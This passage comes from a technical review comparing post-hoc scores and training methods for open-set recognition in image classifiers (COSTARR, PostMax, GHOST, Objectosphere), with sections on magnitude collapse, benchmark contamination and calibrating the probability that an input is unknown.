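Part of this advantage may come from GHOST's better detection, since a higher mean rate lowers the coefficient even if the spread is unchanged. But with DenseNet-121 on 21K-P Easy, GHOST had a lower coefficient of variation than MaxLogit (0.38 compared with 0.51) despite a lower AUROC, which suggests that better detection isn't the whole explanation. A likely reason for the lower coefficient is that GHOST measures each image against the normal spread of its predicted class, so a class with varied images gets more tolerance.

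### COSTARR: features before and after the weights

If a feature's weight for a class is close to zero, the feature hardly affects that class's logit. This helps the network distinguish known classes. For example, a feature that responds to whiskers should have little influence on the logit for trucks. But if the network labels an image "truck" when the whisker feature is strongly active, the label is suspect, even though the whisker feature barely changes the truck logit.

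*COSTARR* (2025) calls its version of this idea the attenuation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that small weights attenuate some features, which helps classification but discards information that could reveal an unknown image. It builds on Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, which is that scores based on logits mainly detect the absence of familiar features. Attenuation would explain why those scores overlook unfamiliar features.

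The proposed remedy is to use the features both before and after the weights. Features before the weights show unexpected activation that the predicted class ignores. Features after the weights emphasise what matters for that class, so harmless variation elsewhere counts for less. COSTARR multiplies each feature by its weight for the predicted class to get a second vector, $h$, and joins it to the original features to form $c = (\varphi, h)$. It then compares $c$ with $\bar c$, the mean of such vectors over correctly labelled training images of that class. The score is

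$$S = \lambda \cdot \frac{1 + \cos(c, \bar c)}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest logit, rescaled so that the smallest and largest logits of correctly labelled training images become 0 and 1.

In the three-feature example, the second image has an unexpected third feature, but its weight is 0, so it doesn't affect the weighted features. The similarity (the fraction in the formula) is 0.95 with the original features alone, 1.00 with the weighted features alone and 0.99 with both. The difference can be much larger in a real network with many more features. For one ImageNet class in Hiera-H, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the most confident unknown images from NINCO, while the average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369.

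The second vector doesn't add information, since anyone can compute it from the features and the fixed weights. It changes how much each feature counts. The product of two joined vectors is

$$c \cdot \bar c = \sum_i (1 + w_i^2)\,\varphi_i\,\bar\varphi_i$$

so a feature with weight $w_i$ counts $1 + w_i^2$ times as much as one with weight 0. The largest weights in three of the networks that *COSTARR* examines are about 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2. In the first two, no feature counts more than 1.16 times as much as another, so the similarity is almost the same as an ordinary cosine between features.

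The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. *COSTARR* tested versions that used only the similarity, both to choose the class and to reject unknown images. Adding the weighted features to the original ones raised AUOSCR by at most 0.3 points on Hiera-H and ConvNeXtV2-H, and by 0.9 to 2.5 points on ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, weighted features alone reached an AUOSCR of 36.5% on NINCO, compared with 68.1% for the original features, though some of that gap may come from choosing the wrong class. These results support keeping the original features more strongly than they support adding the weighted ones.

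Rescaling the logit also affects the ranking in COSTARR, because COSTARR multiplies the rescaled logit by the similarity. Suppose two images have logits of 10.25 and 8.5 and similarities of 0.80 and 0.99. Without rescaling, the products are 8.20 and 8.42, so the second image ranks higher. If training logits range from 2 to 12, the rescaled logits are 0.825 and 0.65, and the products are 0.66 and 0.64, so the first image ranks higher. Applying the same increasing function to every image can change the ranking unless it is the last step, as it is in PostMax.

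The full method had the highest AUROC of six methods on five ImageNet networks and four collections of unknown images. The other five methods were the same as in the PostMax experiments. The NINCO results show how much the networks differ:

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 72.9% | 72.2% | 81.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 79.9% | 76.5% | 81.7% | 86.3% |
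| ConvNeXtV2-H | 83.1% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| ViT-H | 82.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| Hiera-H | 83.5% | 78.6% | 87.2% | 90.7% |

COSTARR also had the highest OOSA in all 20 combinations when the sample unknowns came from OpenImage-O. Its lead over PostMax ranged from 0.1 points on ConvNeXtV2-H to 7.0 points on ResNet-50, both on NINCO.

COSTARR did less well on four collections that the main results leave out because they overlap with the known classes. On ConvNeXtV2-H, PostMax reached an OOSA of 77.9% on Places and COSTARR reached 73.0%. On 21K-P Hard, MSP beat both methods on all five networks. *COSTARR* attributes PostMax's lead on Places to mislabelled data. The Places images that PostMax rejected and COSTARR accepted on ViT-H all looked like ImageNet training images, so accepting them may have been correct. This explanation is reasonable, but the check did not cover images that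 PostMax accepted and COSTARR rejected.

### What each method has to store

The table compares the three methods with the energy score for a network with 1,000 classes and 1,280 features:

| Method | Inputs at test time | Labelled training images | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | logits | no | 0 |
| PostMax, division only | logits and features | no | 0 |
| PostMax with fitted curve | logits and features | yes | 3 |
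| GHOST | logits and features | yes | 2.56 million |
| COSTARR | logits, features and weights | yes | 1.28 million means and 2 logit limits |

The fitted curve doesn't affect the ranking, so PostMax without it is a simple post-hoc score that needs no training data. GHOST stores a mean and a standard deviation for every feature of every class, twice as many numbers as there are weights in the last layer. COSTARR needs to store only the mean features, because multiplying them by the weights gives the other half of $\bar c$.

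These amounts of memory are small compared with a large network, so access to labelled images is the more serious requirement. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that one pass over validation images would also be enough to fit GHOST. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, compared with about 1,300 for training. For a normally distributed feature, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 10% with 50 images and 2% with 1,300. Someone with a downloaded network but no labelled images could still use the energy score or PostMax's ratio, but could not fit GHOST or COSTARR.

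## Simple scores and fitted methods compared on the same networks

The inventors of most of these methods chose their own networks and test images, and often left out closely competing methods. For example, the published tables for GHOST omit PostMax, and those for COSTARR omit GHOST. It is fairer to train a network once, store the features and logits of every test image, and compute all the scores from those stored values.

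Van den Bergh and colleagues did this with MSP, MaxLogit, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST, and repeated it for five ways of training the network. Their small tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, take four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown ones from CIFAR-100. Their large tests are three splits of ImageNet:

- **P1:** The known classes are dogs, and the unknown ones are things like vehicles, devices and food.
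- **P2:** The known classes are some of the hunting dogs, and the unknown ones are other four-legged animals.
- **P3:** The known and unknown classes come from the same broad groups.

They trained every network from scratch, because a downloaded one might already have learned from images of the unknown classes. With ordinary training, the AUOSCRs were:

| Score | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
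|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 92.2% | 90.4% | 75.6% | 64.9% | 78.1% |
| MaxLogit | 94.4% | 92.5% | 76.8% | 68.5% | 77.9% |
| OpenMax | 92.9% | 91.2% | 76.5% | 66.3% | 77.9% |
| PostMax | 92.8% | 90.7% | 76.7% | 68.8% | 78.9% |
| GHOST | 93.0% | 90.0% | 77.1% | 69.1% | 78.8% |

On the CIFAR tests, only MaxLogit clearly improved on MSP, by just over two points. On ImageNet, GHOST came first on P1 and P2 and PostMax on P3, but their leads over MaxLogit were small. GHOST beat MSP by 1.5 points on P1 and 4.2 on P2, while MaxLogit beat it by 1.2 and 3.6. Van den Bergh and colleagues give standard deviations over five trials for CIFAR but none for ImageNet, so a gap of a few tenths of a point on ImageNet could be chance.

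These results give little support for fitting distributions. PostMax's fitted curve cannot change the ranking, so PostMax owes its AUOSCR to dividing the largest logit by the feature magnitude, which needs no training data. OpenMax's curves affect the ranking, but OpenMax never had a higher AUOSCR than MaxLogit. The only support comes from GHOST, which fits a mean and a standard deviation to each feature and gains 0.3 to 0.9 points over MaxLogit on ImageNet.

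OpenMax's best settings are also hard to reconcile with its theory. Van den Bergh and colleagues searched for them on validation images and found that a tail size of 750 worked best on P1 and P2. An ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images, so this "tail" is more than half of the class. Extreme value theory describes only the far end of a distribution and does not apply to such a fit.

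PostMax's success is puzzling for a different reason. It divides by the feature vector's magnitude on the premise that unknown images have longer vectors than known ones. *SmoothOperator* (2026) repeats this premise for large models, and *COSTARR* describes it as contradicting other studies. In van den Bergh and colleagues' networks, unknown images had shorter vectors, yet PostMax still had a higher AUROC than MaxLogit on P2 and P3. The direction of the features must therefore carry most of the useful information on those two splits.

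In additional tests, the energy score behaved much like the other simple scores. ReAct and ASH-S, which edit the features before scoring, performed poorly on P3, and their results varied widely between CIFAR trials.

### Similar classes and strict thresholds

AUOSCR averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. The next table fixes the threshold so that 1% of unknown images get through. It gives the share of known images that the system then accepts and labels correctly:

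| Score | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.8% | 54.2% | 53.4% | 21.8% | 21.4% |
| MaxLogit | 72.5% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 25.0% | 14.6% |
| OpenMax | 67.8% | 58.4% | 65.0% | 24.5% | 20.9% |
| PostMax | 64.6% | 51.8% | 65.9% | 30.5% | 17.7% |
| GHOST | 28.1% | 11.6% | 71.4% | 30.3% | 20.1% |

GHOST does far better than the other methods on P1, where the unknown classes look nothing like dogs. On P3, MSP comes first and MaxLogit last, even though MaxLogit has the higher AUROC (87.7% against 86.4%). MaxLogit ranks more pairs of known and unknown images correctly, but some unknown images must get logits as high as those of the clearest known ones. This is to be expected when an unknown class closely resembles a known one, since it activates the same features.

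GHOST has the same problem on CIFAR, but more severely. When 10% of unknown images got through on CIFAR+10, GHOST handled 87.7% of known images correctly, against 84.5% for MSP. When only 1% got through, GHOST's figure fell to 28.1%. A few unknown images evidently received very high scores, perhaps because GHOST divides by a sum of deviations that can become very small.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* had found a similar conflict between measures in 2024, on the same three ImageNet splits. It compared MSP, MaxLogit and OpenMax with two other methods. One was the Extreme Value Machine, which fits Weibull curves to the distances between images of different classes instead of images of the same class. The other, PROSER, fine-tunes the network and so isn't a post-hoc score. With ordinary training, the results for unknown classes included:

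| Score | P1, AUROC | P1, known images correct at 1% | P3, AUROC | P3, known images correct at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.1% | 31.9% | 80.1% | 54.0% |
| MaxLogit | 96.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 51.9% |
| OpenMax | 92.0% | 55.4% | 81.0% | 54.6% |
| Extreme Value Machine | 91.6% | 30.7% | 81.5% | 52.4% |

MaxLogit has the highest AUROC on both splits. At the stated thresholds, OpenMax does better on both, though on P3 it is barely ahead of MSP. According to the 2024 evaluation, no method clearly beat MSP when known and unknown classes were similar. PostMax and GHOST, which were not included in that evaluation, have since improved on MSP on P3, but by less than one point of AUOSCR.

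The two evaluations also show that the ranking depends on training. On P2, OpenMax had a lower AUROC than MSP in the 2024 evaluation (75.9% against 77.3%) but a higher one in the 2026 evaluation (83.4% against 80.1%). Both evaluations used a ResNet-50 on the same classes, but with different optimisers, and accuracy on the known classes rose from 68.3% to 74.0%.

### Scores that keep the magnitude

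Wang and colleagues compared the simple scores with one another, without any fitted-tail method. They classed MaxLogit and the energy score as magnitude-aware, meaning that both respond to the length of the feature vector. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over five training runs:

| Score | CIFAR-10 against other datasets | Small open-set tests | ImageNet, similar unknown classes | ImageNet, drawings of known classes |
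|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4% | 88.9% | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| MaxLogit | 94.4% | 90.3% | 75.1% | 86.7% |
| Energy score | 94.5% | 90.3% | 75.0% | 87.0% |
| MaxLogit after ReAct | 93.3% | 90.0% | 75.1% | 84.8% |

On small images, the magnitude-aware scores beat MSP by about one point. Clipping the features with ReAct did not help, and pruning them with ASH before taking the largest logit lowered the two small-image averages to 89.3% and 85.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that ReAct helps little when the classifier is already very accurate.

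They conclude that magnitude-aware scores remain the best choice at ImageNet scale, but their results don't support this for open-set recognition. MSP, MaxLogit and the energy score all averaged 80.7% AUROC on the tests with unknown classes. The overall advantage of the magnitude-aware scores comes from images of known classes that look unusual, such as drawings and corrupted photographs. An open-set recogniser should accept these images, so a score that rejects more of them is worse for that purpose.

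Training with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, can also remove the advantage on small images. With mixup, the CIFAR-10 average against other datasets was 87.8% for MSP, 86.6% for MaxLogit and 83.5% for the energy score. Wang and colleagues suspect that splitting the label between two classes reduces the largest activations. MaxLogit still beat MSP by 1.5 points on the small open-set tests.

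### Training with known unknowns

Three of van den Bergh and colleagues' five training methods use known unknowns. The simplest treats them as one extra class with its own output. Outlier Exposure trains the network to give them equal probabilities for all known classes. The Objectosphere loss, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, does much the same and also shortens their feature vectors. Another method, ARPL, uses only known classes and, for each class, learns a point that represents everything outside that class.

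On the CIFAR tests, known unknowns improved results more than any choice of score did. They raised MSP's AUOSCR on CIFAR+50 from 90.4% to at least 96.2% with all three methods. But both the known unknowns and the unknown classes there come from CIFAR-100, while the known classes come from CIFAR-10. The network may therefore have learned partly to tell the two datasets apart.

P3 offers no such shortcut, because all its classes come from ImageNet and many are similar:

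| Training | MSP | MaxLogit | OpenMax | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| ARPL | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| Extra output | 77.8% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 77.7% | 77.0% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Objectosphere | 78.1% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 76.9% | 78.3% |

When training uses only known classes, the gains from training and scoring add up. GHOST scores 1.5 points higher than MSP on P1 whether the network had ordinary training or ARPL. When training also uses known unknowns, the best score depends on the training method. PostMax scores 1.9 points higher than MSP with the extra output but 1.2 points lower with Objectosphere.

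Van den Bergh and colleagues report a largest gain of 8.3 points, from adding PostMax to the network with the extra output on P3. This figure seems to refer to OOSA, the accuracy on known and unknown images at a threshold chosen beforehand, rather than AUOSCR, although their results table shows OOSA rising by 8.7 points, from 70.7% to 79.4%. The 1.2-point loss they quote alongside it is in AUOSCR, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

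Most of this gain only makes up for the extra output's harmful effect on MSP's threshold. With ordinary training, MSP reached an OOSA of 78.2% and PostMax 79.1%, close to its 79.4% with the extra output. MSP's AUROC was almost the same with the extra output (86.5%) as without it (86.4%), so its ranking of images does not explain the problem. A more likely cause is that the network has trained on the known unknowns and gives them low scores. A low threshold is then enough to reject them during validation, but it accepts too many images of classes that the network has never seen. On P2, GHOST had a higher OOSA without the extra output (80.0%) than with it (79.0%).

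The 2024 evaluation trained networks with a loss close to Outlier Exposure, then tested them on new images of the known unknown classes and on classes absent from training. On P3, MSP's AUROC was 91.2% for the known unknown classes and 83.4% for the absent ones. A developer who tests only on the kinds of outside images used in training will therefore overestimate how well the system rejects other kinds.

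### Magnitude collapse

Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere both make the feature vectors of known unknowns short. Equal probabilities require equal logits, and without biases a vector of length zero gives every class a logit of 0. Objectosphere adds a penalty on the length itself:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ \xi - \lVert\varphi\rVert^2) & \text{for known images} \\ \lVert\varphi\rVert^2 & \text{for known unknowns} \end{cases}$$

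The constant $\xi$ is the squared length that known images should reach.

This works well if the two groups look different, but not if they look alike. Suppose a known image and a known unknown are so similar that the network gives both the toy features (2, 1), whose squared length is 5. With $\xi = 10$, each has a penalty of 5. Halving the features changes the penalties to 8.75 and 1.25, but the total is still 10, so keeping the known image's vector long no longer lowers the total penalty. If such known unknowns outnumber the known images, the total penalty is lowest at length zero.

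The rest of the loss has a similar effect. In a network with four classes, the pair's combined loss is lowest when softmax gives the known class 0.625 (halfway between 1 and 0.25) and each other class 0.125. The top logit then exceeds each of the others by only 1.61. Without the look-alike, the loss would keep falling as that gap grew.

Known classes that resemble the known unknowns also end up with short feature vectors, close to those of unknown images and of one another. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse. Because the training has changed the features themselves, no post-hoc score can restore the lost information.

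If the toy image's features shrink tenfold, to (0.2, 0.1), its MaxLogit falls from 3 to 0.3, and its PostMax ratio, in the version that adds 1 to the magnitude, falls from 0.93 to 0.25. MSP also falls, from 0.865 to 0.33, so it depends on magnitude, although van den Bergh and colleagues class it as independent of it. GHOST held up best on P3, probably because it compares each image with the average features of its own class, which have shrunk too. Multiplying the logit by the magnitude instead of dividing by it did not fix PostMax.

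The extra output avoids the problem because it gives known unknowns their own target. For the look-alike pair, the best softmax output is 0.5 for the known class and 0.5 for the extra one. Both logits must then be far above the rest, which requires a vector with a large norm.

Van den Bergh and colleagues also derive how long a vector has to be for a confident prediction. The softmax output for class $c$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ when $e^{z_c}$ is more than $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times the sum of the other exponentials. With $C$ outputs, that sum is at most $C-1$ times its largest term. Taking logarithms gives a sufficient length:

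$$\lVert\varphi\rVert > \frac{\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} + \log(C-1)}{g}$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the two largest logits for a vector of length 1 in the same direction. For the toy image $g$ is 2/2.24, or 0.89, so any length above 6.37 guarantees an output of at least 0.99. The sum is also at least as large as its largest term, so dropping $\log(C-1)$ gives a minimum length of 5.14, and no shorter vector in that direction can reach 0.99. The toy image has length 2.24, so training with the extra output would push it outwards whether it was a known image or a known unknown.

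The evidence for magnitude collapse on ImageNet is good. On P3, with Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere, a known class's average feature magnitude explained up to 38% of the variation in how often the system accepted and correctly labelled that class's images. On P1, where the known unknowns are less similar to the known classes, magnitude often explained less than 10%. Repeating the P2 tests with a Swin transformer produced a similar pattern.

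A smaller experiment with handwriting is less clear. The known classes were the ten digits and the known unknowns were the letters a to m, which include look-alikes for 1 (i and l) and for 9 (g). These are the lowest and highest shares of correctly handled images across the five scores:

| Training | Digit 1 | Digit 9 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1–97.6% | 89.5–91.9% | 86.7–97.9% |
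| Extra output | 67.0–94.8% | 92.4–95.6% | 95.2–99.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 65.7–86.6% | 94.2–97.2% | 96.7–99.8% |
| Objectosphere | 58.1–88.7% | 93.6–95.3% | 97.7–99.6% |

Results for digit 1 got worse, as predicted, but results for digit 9 were better than with ordinary training. The extra output also lowered the result for digit 1 to 67.0% with at least one score. Van den Bergh and colleagues write that methods without magnitude manipulation stayed between 83.8% and 98%, which is true of ordinary training and ARPL but not of the extra output.

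Wang and colleagues had already seen Outlier Exposure fail at scale, which they attributed to outside images that did not resemble the unknown classes closely enough. But in van den Bergh and colleagues' tests, the extra output was trained on the same images as Outlier Exposure and did not fail, so the loss function must also be part of the cause.

The 2024 evaluation found the equal-probability loss better than an extra output, which seems to contradict the later result. However, it gave known unknowns less weight when training the extra output, and it did not include PostMax or GHOST, which benefit from longer vectors. Even so, MaxLogit's AUROC on P3 was higher with the extra output (84.9%) than with the equal-probability loss (83.4%), while MSP did better with the equal-probability loss.

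### Text classifiers and frozen encoders

Almost all of this evidence comes from images, but *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested four scores on two small language models, BERT and GPT-2. The models classified scientific abstracts into 132 known subjects, and another 44 subjects served as unknown classes.

| Score | BERT, OOSA | BERT, AUOSCR | GPT-2, OOSA | GPT-2, AUOSCR |
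|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.0% | 25.1% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| MaxLogit | 31.9% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 23.6% |
| COSTARR | 31.9% | 23.6% | 30.3% | 22.3% |
| Energy score | 17.2% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 15.0% |

COSTARR, which compares an input with stored class averages, did no better than the two simplest scores. The energy score did much worse, which is odd because with 132 classes it can exceed MaxLogit by at most 4.88. Either the largest logits differed little between documents, or the temperature was too high.

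All the scores did badly, so the test is weak evidence about which is best. AUOSCR was probably low because accuracy on the known classes was low. It reached 68.2% for BERT in a trial run with only eight subjects. Yang and colleagues found that COSTARR kept its accuracy over a wider range of thresholds than MSP did, which they take as a sign that it discriminates better. The difference may only reflect how the two scores' values are spread between 0 and 1, since rescaling a score moves its best threshold without changing the ranking.

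The choice of network can matter much more than the choice of score. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, froze three pretrained image encoders and trained only a linear layer on six CIFAR-10 classes, with the other four as unknowns. The AUROCs were:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.1% | 65.7% | 84.5% |
| Energy score | 64.6% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
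| Mahalanobis score | 48.1% | 49.1% | 87.7% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 52.6% | 50.9% | 88.0% |

The two methods that use stored training features were close to random guessing on the first two encoders and slightly ahead of the energy score on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Testing only one encoder could have led to either conclusion. The encoders had probably seen objects like the "unknown" ones in pretraining. Van den Bergh and colleagues avoided this problem by training from scratch.

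### Known objects in the unknown test images

Every comparison so far assumes that the unknown test images contain nothing the classifier knows. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this by looking at 400 random images from each of the usual test sets for ImageNet classifiers. These are the shares that showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes:

| Test set | Images with a known object |
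|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| The 360 classes in the OpenMax experiment | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping labels. For example, the 360 classes include "organ pipe", although "organ" is a known class. Others come from objects that happen to appear in the same photograph, such as a plate in a photograph of a table knife.

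Contamination can penalise the better detector. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a flying fox, which is not a known class, has oranges, which are, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the system rejected the image, which the benchmark counts as a success.

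It also makes methods look more alike. Suppose a share $p$ of the supposedly unknown images score just like ordinary known ones. A detector whose true AUROC is $A$ then appears to have

$$A' = (1-p)\,A + \frac{p}{2}$$

With $p$ = 41.6%, a perfect detector would reach only 79.2%, and a true difference of 4 points would shrink to 2.3. Real contamination does less damage than the formula implies, because a known object in the background usually gets a lower score than one that fills the picture. On the easy benchmark, for example, the formula gives a ceiling of 73.3%, but Wang and colleagues measured about 80%.

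The near-tie between MSP and MaxLogit on ImageNet was measured on these two benchmarks. Shrinkage alone cannot explain it, since undoing the shrinkage would only widen the gap on the hard benchmark from 0.04 to 0.07 points. But contamination may favour MSP. An image that shows two known objects can have two large logits, like vector C, so MaxLogit accepts it and MSP rejects it. The benchmark then wrongly counts MSP's rejection as correct.

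When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, a vision transformer's FPR95s fell, and the better method improved more. On a set of unknown species, the improvement was 25.6% for MSP and 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score. They then built NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 unknown classes, and tested eleven detection methods on it with many networks, but few of the methods consistently outperformed MSP.

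The original OpenMax result needs a correction too. If the 26.9% figure is right, about 4,000 of the 15,000 images of unknown classes contained a known object, and accepting them counted as an error. The three ImageNet splits avoid overlapping labels because they divide up a single list of classes, but an image of an unknown class can still happen to contain a known object. For example, a photo of a car with a dog at the window would count as unknown in P1, where the known classes are dogs.

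### Missing comparisons

None of these studies tested a sum of cubes of the logits or features, a sum of exponentials of the features, or the feature magnitude used alone. The energy score is the only sum they tested, so it remains unknown whether cubing works better or worse than taking exponentials on the same network.

The comparisons of fitted methods are also incomplete. Both evaluations on the three ImageNet splits included the later version of OpenMax, which uses cosine distances between features, but neither included MetaMax or the original OpenMax, which uses distances between logits. No table includes PostMax, GHOST and COSTARR together, and there are no OpenMax results for the large pretrained networks used in their original papers.

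The missing test of power sums would take little compute, because every score can be calculated from the same stored features and logits. It could raise both to powers such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, with and without clipping, and compare the sums with MaxLogit, the energy score and PostMax's ratio on P1, P2 and P3. AUROC alone would not be enough, because a few unknown images with one very large feature would hurt results most at the strict thresholds where MaxLogit fell behind MSP on P3.

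## Whether a score is a probability that the class is unknown

AUROC, FPR95 and AUOSCR depend only on how a score ranks the inputs. Someone deciding whether a doubtful image is worth an expert's time also needs to know how likely the image is to belong to an unknown class.

### Ranking and calibration

In the earlier example, the four known inputs score 9, 7, 6 and 4, and the four unknown ones score 5, 3, 2 and 1. One way to turn a score $s$ into an estimated probability that the input is unknown is $1 - s/10$, which gives values from 0.1 to 0.9. Dividing these by ten gives values from 0.01 to 0.09. Both versions rank the inputs in the same order, so the AUROC is 15/16 either way. But half of the inputs are unknown, and the second version assigns every input a probability of at most 9%.

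In a calibrated system, 30% of the inputs that it gives a 30% chance of being unknown really are unknown. Most work on calibration uses a narrower definition, under which 80% of predictions with confidence 0.8 should name the right class. *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* (Qian, Liang and Adams, 2025) also uses this definition and applies it only to inputs from known classes.

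The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 80 of 100 predictions at 0.9 are right and 60 of 100 at 0.6 are right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05. The Brier score instead averages the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest.

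Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking either. If 30% of inputs are unknown, a system that assigns every input a 30% probability of being unknown is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

### Adding a constant logit

Matan's constant term in the softmax denominator turns the energy score into something that looks like a probability. Give "unknown" a logit $b$ that is the same for every input:

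$$P(\text{unknown}) = \frac{e^b}{e^b + \sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s-b}}$$

Here $s$ is the energy score, and $b$ is the value of $s$ at which the stated probability is one half. For the three logit vectors used earlier, the results are:

| Vector | Energy score | $b = 2$ | $b = 4$ | $b = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| B | 3.15 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| C | 5.69 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

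The ranking is the same in every column, so AUROC is also the same and can't be used to choose $b$. But C is almost certainly known if $b$ is 2 and probably unknown if $b$ is 6.

The result also depends on the common level of the logits, which ordinary training does not fix. Adding 2 to each of B's logits lowers the computed probability at $b = 4$ from 0.70 to 0.24. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) uses labelled examples of unknown classes and a modified softmax with a calibration constant that makes the outputs depend on this level. For a downloaded network without such examples, the choice of $b$ needs another justification.

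### The share of unknown inputs

Bayes' rule shows what a justification would require. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are unknown, and let $f_U(s)$ and $f_K(s)$ be the densities of the score among unknown and known inputs. Then

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid s) = \frac{\pi f_U(s)}{\pi f_U(s) + (1-\pi) f_K(s)}$$

A trained network and its training images can provide an estimate of $f_K$, but they contain neither $\pi$ nor $f_U$.

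The share matters a great deal. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of known inputs and 20% of unknown ones, and it receives 10,000 inputs:

| | 1% unknown | 30% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown inputs rejected | 80 of 100 | 2,400 of 3,000 |
| Known inputs rejected | 495 of 9,900 | 350 of 7,000 |
| Chance that a rejected input is unknown | 14% | 87% |
| Chance that an accepted input is unknown | 0.2% | 8% |

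Both columns use the same detector, with an FPR95 of 20%. It rejects 80% of inputs from unknown classes and 5% of inputs from known classes, so a rejection multiplies the odds of "unknown" by 0.80/0.05, or 16, whatever share of inputs is unknown. The resulting probability depends on the odds before the rejection.

The constant-logit formula also assumes that the log-odds of "unknown" fall by exactly 1 whenever the energy score rises by 1, which training does not guarantee. On ImageNet, Guglielmo and Masana found that the energy score varied more among known images than among unknown ones. If both distributions were normal, the correct probability of "unknown" would rise as the score fell, then decline at very low scores, where the wider distribution of known images dominates, and no value of $b$ gives that shape.

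Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, make assumptions strong enough to determine $b$. They study systems that recognise faces, voices and texts from feature vectors of length 1. Each of the $K$ known classes has the density $C e^{\kappa\,\mu_k\cdot\varphi}$, where $\mu_k$ is the direction of the class, $\kappa$ sets how tightly it clusters and $C$ is a normalising constant. Known classes are equally common. Unknown inputs have a share $\beta$ and a uniform density $u$ over all directions. Substituting these into Bayes' rule and treating $\kappa\,\mu_k\cdot\varphi$ as the logits gives the constant-logit formula, with

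$$b = \log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} + \log K + \log\frac{u}{C}$$

The constant therefore combines the share of unknowns, the number of known classes and how thinly unknown inputs are spread compared with known ones. If $b = 4$ is right when 30% of inputs are unknown, then $b$ should be 0.25 when 1% are unknown, and B's probability drops from 0.70 to 0.05.

The assumptions are doubtful. Unknown inputs that resemble known classes don't spread evenly over all directions. A badly blurred photograph of a known person can also land far from every class, and the model then gives "unknown" a probability close to 1. Erlygin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for all their datasets.

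Their results suggest that the probabilities are inaccurate. If the model were right, its probabilities of false acceptance, wrong identification and false rejection would add up to the exact chance that the system's decision is wrong. They measured how well this sum ranks wrong decisions above correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. On IJB-C, a face recognition benchmark, with a threshold that accepted 10% of unknown faces, the sum scored 0.44 and MSP scored 0.75. Weighting the three probabilities using labelled validation data raised the sum's score to 0.84. The measure uses F1, so it doesn't count all errors equally, but an accurate sum would probably still have scored higher than 0.44.

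Labelled data can sometimes provide an estimate of the share of new inputs that belong to unseen classes. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of classes that appear exactly once by the number of labelled examples. If 1,000 wildlife photographs include 40 species that appear once, about 4% of new photographs should show a species not yet on the list. The estimate assumes that the labelled and new photographs come from the same source. It doesn't work for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, because their makers chose the classes and collected many images of each, so no class appears just once and the estimate is zero.

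Xie and colleagues use the estimate to recalibrate an open-set classifier:

1. Train it on 80% of the training data and score the other 20%.
2. Mark each of these held-out examples as new if its class is absent from the 80%.
3. Fit a function that never decreases and that predicts this mark from how unusual the example looks.
4. Rescale the result so that its average matches the Good–Turing estimate, with a cap of 0.9.

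This keeps the ranking, apart from ties, and aims to get the average right, but it comes with no guarantee for individual inputs.

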